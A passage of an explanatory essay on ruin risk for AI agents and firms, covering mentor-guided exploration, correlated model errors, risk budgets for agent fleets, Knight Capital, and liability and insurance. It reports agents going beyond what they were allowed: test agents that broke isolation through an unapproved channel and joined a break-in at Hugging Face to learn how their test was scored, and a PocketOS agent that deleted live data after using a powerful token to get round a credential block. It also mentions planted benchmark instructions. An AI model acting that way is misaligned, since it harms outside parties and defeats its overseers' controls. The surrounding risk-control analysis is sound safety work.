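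Real agents don't have to meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, with two actions to choose from. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 from some unknown moment onwards, or never. With the probabilities they chose, testing the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, versus 0.5 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the second action never giving a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring, though it may miss a better reward.

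A language model whose parameters stay fixed after release is not asymptotically optimal either, so the theorem does not imply that it will be destroyed. The theorem also does not give a time by which destruction must occur, and an agent that explores rarely could survive for a long time. The result matters more to designers, who can't guarantee both survival and eventually optimal behavior in every environment where destruction remains accessible.

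### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a limited amount, so the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a simple simulated environment where mistakes could be permanent, an approximate version did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

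The full version calculates with every environment that a computer could simulate, which no real machine can do. The policies it considers possible at the start must also include the mentor's actual policy. The owner has to trust the mentor not to take the fatal action, since Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a similar agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to its best mentor shrinks to zero. It also proves that, for any event with a simple enough description, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will not cause it until a mentor has. This second result protects against new kinds of disaster, but not against repeating one that a mentor has caused. The paper leaves finding a version that a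 computer can run to future work.

### Asking for help without trying anything

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid calculations over all possible environments. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t be the probability that the action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is

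μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

the survival formula with a different hazard each time. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round approaches zero, which would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rare.

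The agent never observes μ_t, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that these answers carry over between similar situations. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

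Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose, for example, that situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and that which of two actions is safe varies between sections without a pattern. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of a section to one in 20,000 in the middle, or one in 40,000 on average. An agent that takes a million actions but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The risks of its actions add up to about 11, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

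The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior follows a simple enough pattern. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for each possible combination of actions. With a finite VC dimension, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few possibilities. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

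Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and asks the mentor what to do in randomly chosen rounds. When the mentor answers, the algorithm lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action. In other rounds, the agent picks a policy at random according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

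The speed of learning depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

| Measurements per situation | Increase in rounds that halves the regret bound | Increase in rounds that halves the bound on the question rate |
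|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 2.1 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

Describing what a coding agent is doing would probably take far more than ten measurements. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might learn much faster, but for complex work they give no useful guarantee of when the questions would become rare.

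### What a real mentor would have to provide

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is careless. A mentor with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in each round will probably cause one within 10,000 rounds, and an agent with no regret merely does as well as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is nearly always safe.

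A mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day, so even if it asks about only 1 percent of them, the mentor must answer 86 questions a day. The guarantee assumes a careful mentor, so it no longer applies if the mentor starts approving actions without reading the questions.

The assumption about similar situations may be the hardest to meet. Deleting a test database and deleting a live one can involve almost identical commands, but only deleting the live one threatens the company. The agent's measure of distance must place the two far apart, or the agent may treat deleting the live database as familiar and not ask first. The agent at PocketOS was supposed to be working in a test environment when it deleted live data.

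The 2024 algorithm also aims only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues leave open the problem of earning a high reward when the agent's actions affect what happens later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic idea: the agent follows its ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in others. The paper also notes that the objective can represent the total amount of irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe. That fits an owner who could survive losing one customer's records but not a thousand customers'.

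*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that have no mentor to ask and can protect themselves only through caution, in settings where one action can cause unlimited harm. The paper proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret per round approaches zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. An agent would lose that guarantee if its owner moved it to a new kind of work.

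## Many agents acting for one owner

An owner with one agent experiences a single path, however good the average over many copies is. An owner who runs a thousand agents at once can add up what they earn, and so can actually earn the ensemble average. Whether this happens depends on how the agents share their gains and losses, and on how often they fail together.

### Sharing results every round

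Suppose two people play the coin game that adds 50 percent to wealth on heads and takes 40 percent on tails. They toss separate coins, and after every round they put their money together and split it equally. If both have 100 dollars and one wins while the other loses, they end the round with 150 and 60 dollars, and each continues with 105. This happens in half of all rounds. Both win in a quarter of rounds and both lose in another quarter, so the growth rate is

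¼ log 1.5 + ½ log 1.05 + ¼ log 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

A lone player's growth rate is −0.053, and adding one partner removes almost all of that loss. Adding a third player makes the growth rate positive, but only if each player flips a separate coin.

| Players who share | Growth per round, separate coins | Growth per round, one coin for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3% | −5.3% |
| 2 | −0.2% | −5.3% |
| 3 | +1.6% | −5.3% |
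| 10 | +3.9% | −5.3% |
| 100 | +4.8% | −5.3% |

With ever more separate coins, growth approaches log 1.05, or 4.9 percent, which is the rate at which expected wealth grows. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, use this effect to explain why cells and animals share resources even when sharing brings no other benefit. If wealth rises by an average fraction μ per round, with random fluctuations of size σ, N independent players who share equally have a growth rate of about

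μ − σ²/(2N).

In the coin game μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, so breaking even takes just over two players.

The players have to share their money after every round. If a thousand players keep separate accounts and add them up only at the end, the total cannot exceed a thousand times the largest account, so in the long run it almost surely shrinks as fast as each account does. Regular sharing moves money from winners to losers before the next toss and keeps the pool spread evenly across the coins. An owner who gives every agent its own account and never moves money between them does not get this benefit.

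Players can also combine sharing with smaller stakes. A lone player does best by staking a quarter of their wealth, which makes it grow by 0.6 percent a round. Two players who share do best by staking about half of the pool, a quarter on each coin, which doubles the growth rate to 1.2 percent.

Spreading risk across many agents doesn't protect the owner from a loss that affects all of them at once. If an owner sends a hundred delivery robots through a crowd that destroys 1 percent of them on each trip, the owner loses about one robot per round of trips and can treat it as a running cost. But if each of a hundred software agents can erase the company's only database, the risks add up. A hundred agents that take a hundred actions each are as likely to cause ruin as one agent that takes 10,000.

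### Agents that toss the same coin

Most fleets of agents fall somewhere between separate coins and one shared coin. Correlation measures where: it is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always move together. If any two of N agents have correlation ρ, their average result fluctuates as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Putting this effective number in place of N in Peters and Adamou's formula gives the growth rate of a correlated pool. As N rises, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and stops there. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million players count as fewer than two, so they can't make the coin game profitable by sharing.

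Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this limit by asking seven language models how they would trade in 64 market situations. They removed the part of each answer that followed the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared the remainders. Averaging across models, however many, could reduce the variance of the remainder by only about half. Pairs of more capable models also had more similar remainders.

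### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

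Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have got no interview. Part of the difference is legitimate, because accurate models should agree on which applicants are weak.

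Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number hardly changed as the group grew from 5 to 40 copies. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

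Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, the stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one comparison, adding this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40. However, the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which many models probably learn from the same sources, so the correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary work.

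Other studies find a similar range:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), thirty numerical estimates from a typical small model were worth 1.08 independent ones. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59.
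- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used newer models to judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open one was only 0.07, although adding weaker judges did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

To illustrate these numbers, the last column applies Peters and Adamou's formula to the coin game, assuming that the players' tosses are as correlated as the models' errors.

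| Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Growth of a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 estimates from one small model | About 0.9 | 1.1 | −4.4% |
| 3 older models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | −3.6% |
| 10 copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 | −2.3% |
| 6 leading models, judging | 0.44 | 1.9 | −0.4% |
| 10 small models of different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | +0.4% |

Only the last group gets past the break-even point. This is an illustration, because errors on test questions differ from losses at work. Agents that do different jobs for one owner may fail at different times, while agents that read the same faulty instruction may fail together even if their test errors are unrelated.

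Correlations between pairs of agents also do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time and any two of them fail independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three are independent, they all fail together one time in eight. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two have the same result, all three fail together one time in four. If it fails exactly when the first two differ, all three never fail together.

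Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and tests for it in 67 models. All 67 failed together on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent comes from only 17 problems, with a confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. It still limits what an owner can gain from combining these models, because no vote among their answers can be right on a problem that every model gets wrong.

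Ross and colleagues show that agreement among agents can be good or bad, depending on the information they share. In their simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. But when every model also read comments claiming that the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the models all traded in the wrong direction. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

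Correlation between agents' failures can raise or lower an owner's risk of ruin, depending on how many failures the owner can survive. Suppose 50 agents each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. If a single failure would end the company, the risk of ruin is 39 percent when the agents fail independently and 1 percent when they always fail together. If the company can survive five failures but not six, the risk is about one in 90,000 when they fail independently and still 1 percent when they always fail together.

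### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later paused some of its training because of the attack. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

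Agents acting independently, each with a small chance of attacking, would not produce such a number. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack, one or two would typically join, and the chance of ten or more joining would be less than one in a million. Either most of these agents would have attacked on their own, or some followed others. The messages make it plausible that they influenced one another, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

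The attack also counts as only one event when estimating how often such attacks happen, because the 700 agents that joined and the 500 or so that stayed out were not separate trials. Measuring the failure rate of fleets would require observing many fleets.

### A budget for losses that remain

When actions are checked one at a time, each can pass even if together they cause a failure. Three proposals from 2026 add a risk budget that several actions must share. None of them estimates how safe a deployed fleet is. Their evidence is a simulated purchasing department, mathematical proofs with synthetic examples, and benchmark attacks on single workflows.

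Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, imagine a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to risk up to $250,000 a day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that limit. Then an alert about rising prices gives them all a reason to buy at once. Each order passes its own check, but together the orders put far more than $250,000 at risk.

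Their remedy is an account that charges every action for its residual loss, which is what remains after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. The residual loss is uncertain, so the charge is set at its 95th percentile, which the loss exceeds only 5 percent of the time. In the simulation, the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average, and the charge is 52 percent of the value. An order for $15,000 has an expected residual loss of $3,750 and a charge of $7,800. A canceled draft would use much less of the budget than a signed contract for the same sum.

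The agent never sets its own price, because a faulty or hijacked agent could understate it. A trusted program outside the agent handles each order as follows:

1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and looks up the charge. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that fits.
2. It checks the budgets of the agent, of the workflow the agent belongs to, and of the whole company.
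3. If the charge would exceed any of these budgets, it refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all of them in one step.
4. Only then does the order go out. The program confirms the charge when the order is final and releases it if the agent cancels.

The reservation has to come before the order, because if the program only recorded losses afterwards, fifty agents could check the same $250,000 within a second, all find it unspent, and all buy.

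Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the price alert 300 times. With checks on single orders only, exposure exceeded the limit in every run and averaged 2.4 times it. Exposure grew with the size of the fleet, because the limit stayed the same while the number of permitted orders rose. It reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, which is consistent with a true rate of exceeding it of up to 1.3 percent.

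Average exposure with the budget was about 48 percent of the limit at every fleet size. A full budget of $250,000 covers orders worth about $481,000, and the company can't expect to recover a quarter of that, or about $120,000. The unused half is a safety margin, because the budget charges 52 percent of each order's value while the average loss is 25 percent.

Simpler controls did worse. Losses still ended 3 percent over the limit with a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once the limit was reached and had instant information. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, they ended at 2.2 times the limit. Checks on single orders let through an entire $1.5 million transfer when it was split into small pieces. The budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because it counts the total money at risk rather than the number of orders.

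### What the budget refuses and what it misses

This protection also leaves some work undone. The agents could make all their routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of the purchases they proposed during it. Once they had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next budget period. An approval process that could admit up to 50 further orders restored 93 percent of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure. When one workflow misbehaved, giving each workflow its own budget raised the share of work that another could complete from 48 to 89 percent.

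Doubling the budget lets more orders through, but exposure then exceeds the company's limit in 33 percent of runs. Setting every charge at half its proper value has nearly the same effect, 32 percent, because the same budget then covers twice as many orders. Nobody would notice this mistake from the account, because the balance would appear to be within the limit. Charges that are too high are easier to notice because most work stops. At four times the proper charge, the agents could carry out only 5 percent, by value, of what they proposed.

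Correlation between orders causes a subtler failure. Adding up 95th percentiles is normally cautious, because independent orders rarely all go badly at once. But the event that makes every agent buy may also make every order harder to reverse. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cut average recovery during the alert from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the program reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in an alert lasting 50, this failure still occurred in 39 percent of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than not reacting.

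Some evidence suggests that agents do act together in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, attackers had planted instructions in shared documents or messages. On average, the same instruction led to the same outside action in 84 percent of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents had different tasks. Benchmark attackers choose instructions they expect to work, so ordinary instructions may lead to the same action less often.

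For an owner worried about ruin, a more basic weakness of the 95th percentile is that it ignores rare catastrophic losses. If an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the company and is otherwise harmless, its 95th-percentile loss is zero. If risk is counted this way, an agent could take the action any number of times. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their design would also work with other measures, such as expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the percentile.

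*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a measure of this kind within a single workflow. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, scores how dangerous each is, and averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst. If the result exceeds the workflow's remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another, and after repeated rejections it stops. In tests with four language models, this reduced the average success rate of attacks written directly into the prompt from 77 to 45 percent. At that rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. Sampling is also likely to miss very rare disasters.

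### A budget for the probability of disaster

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, a scheme that budgets the probability of catastrophe instead of the size of losses. It applies to an agent that creates sub-agents, which may create more of their own. Most sub-agents only search, write and test inside a sandbox, an environment whose controls rule out the catastrophe in question. A sub-agent uses part of the budget only when it gets permission to do something irreversible outside the sandbox.

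Let H_i be the event that the i-th approved action causes a catastrophe. Before approving it, a gatekeeper program sets an allowance a_i that is at least as large as the probability of H_i, given everything known at that moment. The allowances may never add up to more than a fixed total δ. The chance of any catastrophe is at most the sum of the chances of each one, so

P(any catastrophe) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ E[a₁ + a₂ + …] ≤ δ.

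The middle step works because the probability of H_i is the average, over all possible histories, of its probability given the history, and that conditional probability never exceeds the allowance. The proof does not require independent actions or a number of agents fixed in advance. With a total of 1 percent and allowances of one in 10,000, the gatekeeper can approve 100 actions. If the actions are independent and each carries exactly its allowed risk, the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.995 percent, just below the 1 percent bound. To approve actions forever, the gatekeeper would need ever smaller allowances, just as permanent survival requires hazards with a finite sum.

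A parent agent can compare more candidate solutions if its budget is reduced when it acts rather than when it creates each sub-agent. In one of Wang's synthetic examples, the budget is 5 percent. If 1 percent is deducted for each sub-agent the parent creates, it can compare only five candidates. If 1 percent is deducted only for the chosen candidate, the best number to compare is 14, and the result is about 6 percent better after accounting for the extra search.

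A risk allowance is hard to keep valid when the agents choose which actions to request. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and half have a two-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A monitor that rates every proposal at one in 10,000 is right on average. But if a parent agent handles the easy cases in the sandbox and requests outside permission only for the difficult ones, every approved action may carry twice the rated risk. A hundred approvals would then use up a 1 percent allowance but carry a risk of almost 2 percent. The PocketOS case shows how such selection can arise, because the agent used its powerful access token only after a credential problem blocked the ordinary route.

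Wang's theorem assumes valid allowances and gives no method for obtaining them. Direct testing would require about 30,000 failure-free trials to support an allowance of one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The trials would have to use actions that agents actually select for approval, and the allowance could become outdated if the agents began selecting actions differently.

### When authority multiplies

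Without a budget, the total risk depends on how many sub-agents receive the right to act. Suppose each agent with this right passes it to R sub-agents on average, and each agent causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. A tree of agents is harmless only if the first agent is harmless and so is the tree below each sub-agent. If the number of sub-agents with authority varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, the chance h that the whole tree is harmless satisfies

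h = (1 − p)e^(R(h − 1)).

Wang solves this equation for a local risk of one in 200. Solving it for one in 10,000 gives the last column.

| Sub-agents given authority, on average | Chance of catastrophe, local risk 1 in 200 | Chance of catastrophe, local risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 0.025% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% | 51.1% |

With R at 0.6, the tree contains 2.5 agents on average, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the local risk. Reducing the local risk by a factor of ten reduces the total risk by the same factor.

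With R at exactly 1, every tree eventually stops growing, but some grow very large first. About one tree in 125 contains more than 10,000 agents, and these trees account for much of the 1.4 percent. A tree's total risk is proportional to the square root of each agent's risk, so cutting the total risk tenfold requires cutting each agent's risk a hundredfold.

With R at 1.4, there is a 51 percent chance that the tree never stops growing. An endless tree contains infinitely many chances of catastrophe, so making the agents safer only delays the disaster. Real trees stop because computing power and time run out. Ten generations below the first agent, a tree with R at 1.4 contains about 99 agents on average. If the local risk is one in 10,000 per agent, the chance of catastrophe is then at most 1 percent. After twenty generations, the tree contains about 2,900 agents on average, and the chance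 is at most 29 percent.

This risk depends on how many sub-agents receive authority, however many the parent creates. A parent that creates three sub-agents keeps R below 1 by giving authority to fewer than a third of them on average. A flaw shared by all the agents would undo much of this benefit. If there is a 1 percent chance that their common model contains a flaw that is certain to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1 percent, however few agents act.

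Wang's budget limits the total even if R is above 1, as long as the allowances are valid. A parent can divide its remaining allowance among its sub-agents but can't copy it. If it has 0.4 percent left and gives 0.1 percent to each of four sub-agents, it has none left for risky actions of its own.

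## Organizations that one failure can end

If a robot is destroyed but its owner can buy another, the loss is only an expense, and a new copy of a software agent costs almost nothing. A failure that one part of a system cannot recover from may be an ordinary loss for the whole, so whether it counts as ruin always depends on the level considered.

The firm is one level up from the agent. If a firm can't pay its debts, its shareholders lose their stake and its staff lose their jobs, but its customers usually find another supplier and somebody buys its equipment. A whole industry can also end, for instance if one company's disaster leads governments to ban the product. People then do without the product or use a substitute. But if society as a whole ended, nothing outside it could take its place.

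A part's failure is an ordinary loss for the whole only if the damage stays within that part and the parts don't all fail together. When both conditions hold, society may want firms to take risks that will probably ruin them. Suppose 100 start-ups each put all their money into an independent project with a 10 percent chance of returning 20 times the investment and a 90 percent chance of returning nothing. Most will fail, but together they double the money on average, and the chance that every one fails is about one in 38,000. If all 100 projects succeed or fail together because they depend on the same unproven technology, the chance of losing everything is 90 percent.

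The first condition can also fail. A cheap agent may be able to destroy the firm that owns it, and a small firm may be able to do far more damage than the firm is worth.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

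The fault built up over nine years.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. A counter told the function to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
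3. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and started the old function. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already completed.

The software made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

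Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too. The account where the positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, had no automatic alarm and ran late on busy days.

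Knight took on about $150 million of unwanted positions a minute. An automatic limit of $500 million for the whole firm, checked before each order, would have stopped the software after three or four minutes, with a loss of around $35 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions. The risk budgets that researchers proposed for AI agents in 2026 work on the same principle.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The next loss was about 60 times as large. A near miss lowers the hazard only if the firm looks for other ways the same kind of failure could happen.

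The order does not give a figure for Knight's capital, but it refers to "significant net capital problems", meaning trouble with the reserve a broker must hold. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors rescued it. In July 2013, less than a year after the losses, Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm. Knight was no longer independent, but its trading business continued under the new parent.

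The morning disrupted the wider market but was far from ruinous for it. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of their volume. Some traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Other people gained much of what Knight lost.

Knight's router followed fixed instructions and made no judgements of its own. The case is therefore evidence about speed and unchecked authority, which an AI agent may also have, but not about how AI agents make decisions.

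### Assets of 100 and a harm of 1,000

Knight had a strong reason to avoid its trading losses because they fell mainly on Knight itself. A firm has less reason to avoid losses that fall on other people. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a court can't collect money that the firm doesn't have. Shavell (1986) analyzed how these limits change behavior in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

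Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and is considering an activity with a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000.

| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 1 |
| Smallest gain that justifies the activity | 10 | About 1 |

If the activity earns 5, going ahead benefits the firm even though society loses 5 on average. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the company can't lose more than $100 million.

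The firm also takes too little care. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It reduces expected harm by 9, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. Under strict liability, a firm has to pay for any harm it causes, and the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has assets above about 555. Under a negligence rule, the threshold falls to 500, because a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. A firm with assets of 100 skips the precaution under either rule.

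A large company can put itself in the same position by running the dangerous activity through a subsidiary with few assets.

Shareholders who own small parts of many companies have a further reason to tolerate ruin. One bankruptcy costs them little, and across all their holdings they receive close to the ensemble average. They would want each company to maximize its expected profit and count its own destruction as a loss of 100. Managers and staff depend on one company and may be more cautious, so a firm can be more careful than these shareholders would want.

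### Gambling when almost nothing is left

As a firm gets closer to failure, its shareholders have less to lose. For them, a risky action is worth taking if its extra gain exceeds the probability of ruin times the value of what they still own. When they own 100, an action with a 1 percent risk of ruin has to bring in more than 1. If debts reduce their stake to 5, it only has to bring in more than 0.05, even though ruin could still cause 1,000 in harm to other people.

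Shareholders may then prefer a bet that loses money on average. For example, a firm might have 100 and owe its lenders 120 at the end of the year. If it does nothing, the lenders get 100 and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead put everything into a venture that has a 40 percent chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns nothing. The venture loses 20 on average. But if it succeeds, the shareholders keep 80 after the firm repays the debt, so the venture is worth 32 to them. The lenders' expected payment falls from 100 to 48.

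This is the bold play that suits a gambler who must reach a target against unfavorable odds, except that the firm is gambling with its lenders' money. Lenders know this and can demand higher interest or limit risk in the loan contract, but a bystander whom the firm injures never had the chance to negotiate.

### Capital for all but one year in 200

Lawmakers can require a firm to have more of its own money at stake. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses over the coming year with a probability of 99.5 percent. An insurer that only just met this standard every year would have a 22 percent chance of losing more than its capital in at least one year out of 50.

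That may be tolerable when other insurers can take over the failed company's customers. If 1,000 insurers each face a 1-in-200 risk independently, about five fail in an average year. If they all depend on the same event, all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 200 on average, and none fail in the other years. Each insurer meets the standard in both cases, but the industry disappears only in the second.

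*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) extends the argument to any firm that could do serious harm. Requiring firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance can lead them to take fewer risks and more care, but a minimum asset requirement also shuts out some small firms whose activities are worthwhile. In the example above, a firm would need assets of 1,000 to bear the full harm itself.

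Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. The fair premium for full cover in the example is 10, the expected harm, so a firm required to pay it would give up an activity that earns only 5. Few such firms would buy the cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that a firm with assets of 100 could never pay for anyway. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the possible harm. An owner with square-root utility buys none if assets are below about 500, but an owner with logarithmic utility would pay the 10 to avoid any risk of total loss.

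Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can check what precautions they take. The insurer will then charge less to firms that take them. Otherwise, an insured firm has less reason to be careful than it did without insurance, because the insurer will pay for its losses.

Insurance also relies on failures happening at different times. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a million-dollar claim each year, should expect 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, enough money for about 127 of them will cover all but one year in 200. But if all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1 percent is the chance of a fault that hits everyone, the insurer needs enough money for all 10,000 claims, even though the average is still 100 a year.

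The 1-in-200 standard, like the 95th-percentile charges in the purchasing agents' budget, leaves out rarer disasters. If the independent claims continue and a shared fault has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in any year, an insurer could meet the standard with enough money for about 132 claims, but would have to pay 10,000 in the year of the fault.

### Insurers and AI agents

In 2025, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so they neither explicitly included nor excluded losses that it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is still covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have started to replace silent cover with wording that explicitly covers or excludes AI.

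In filings made public in November 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims connected with "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions straight away.

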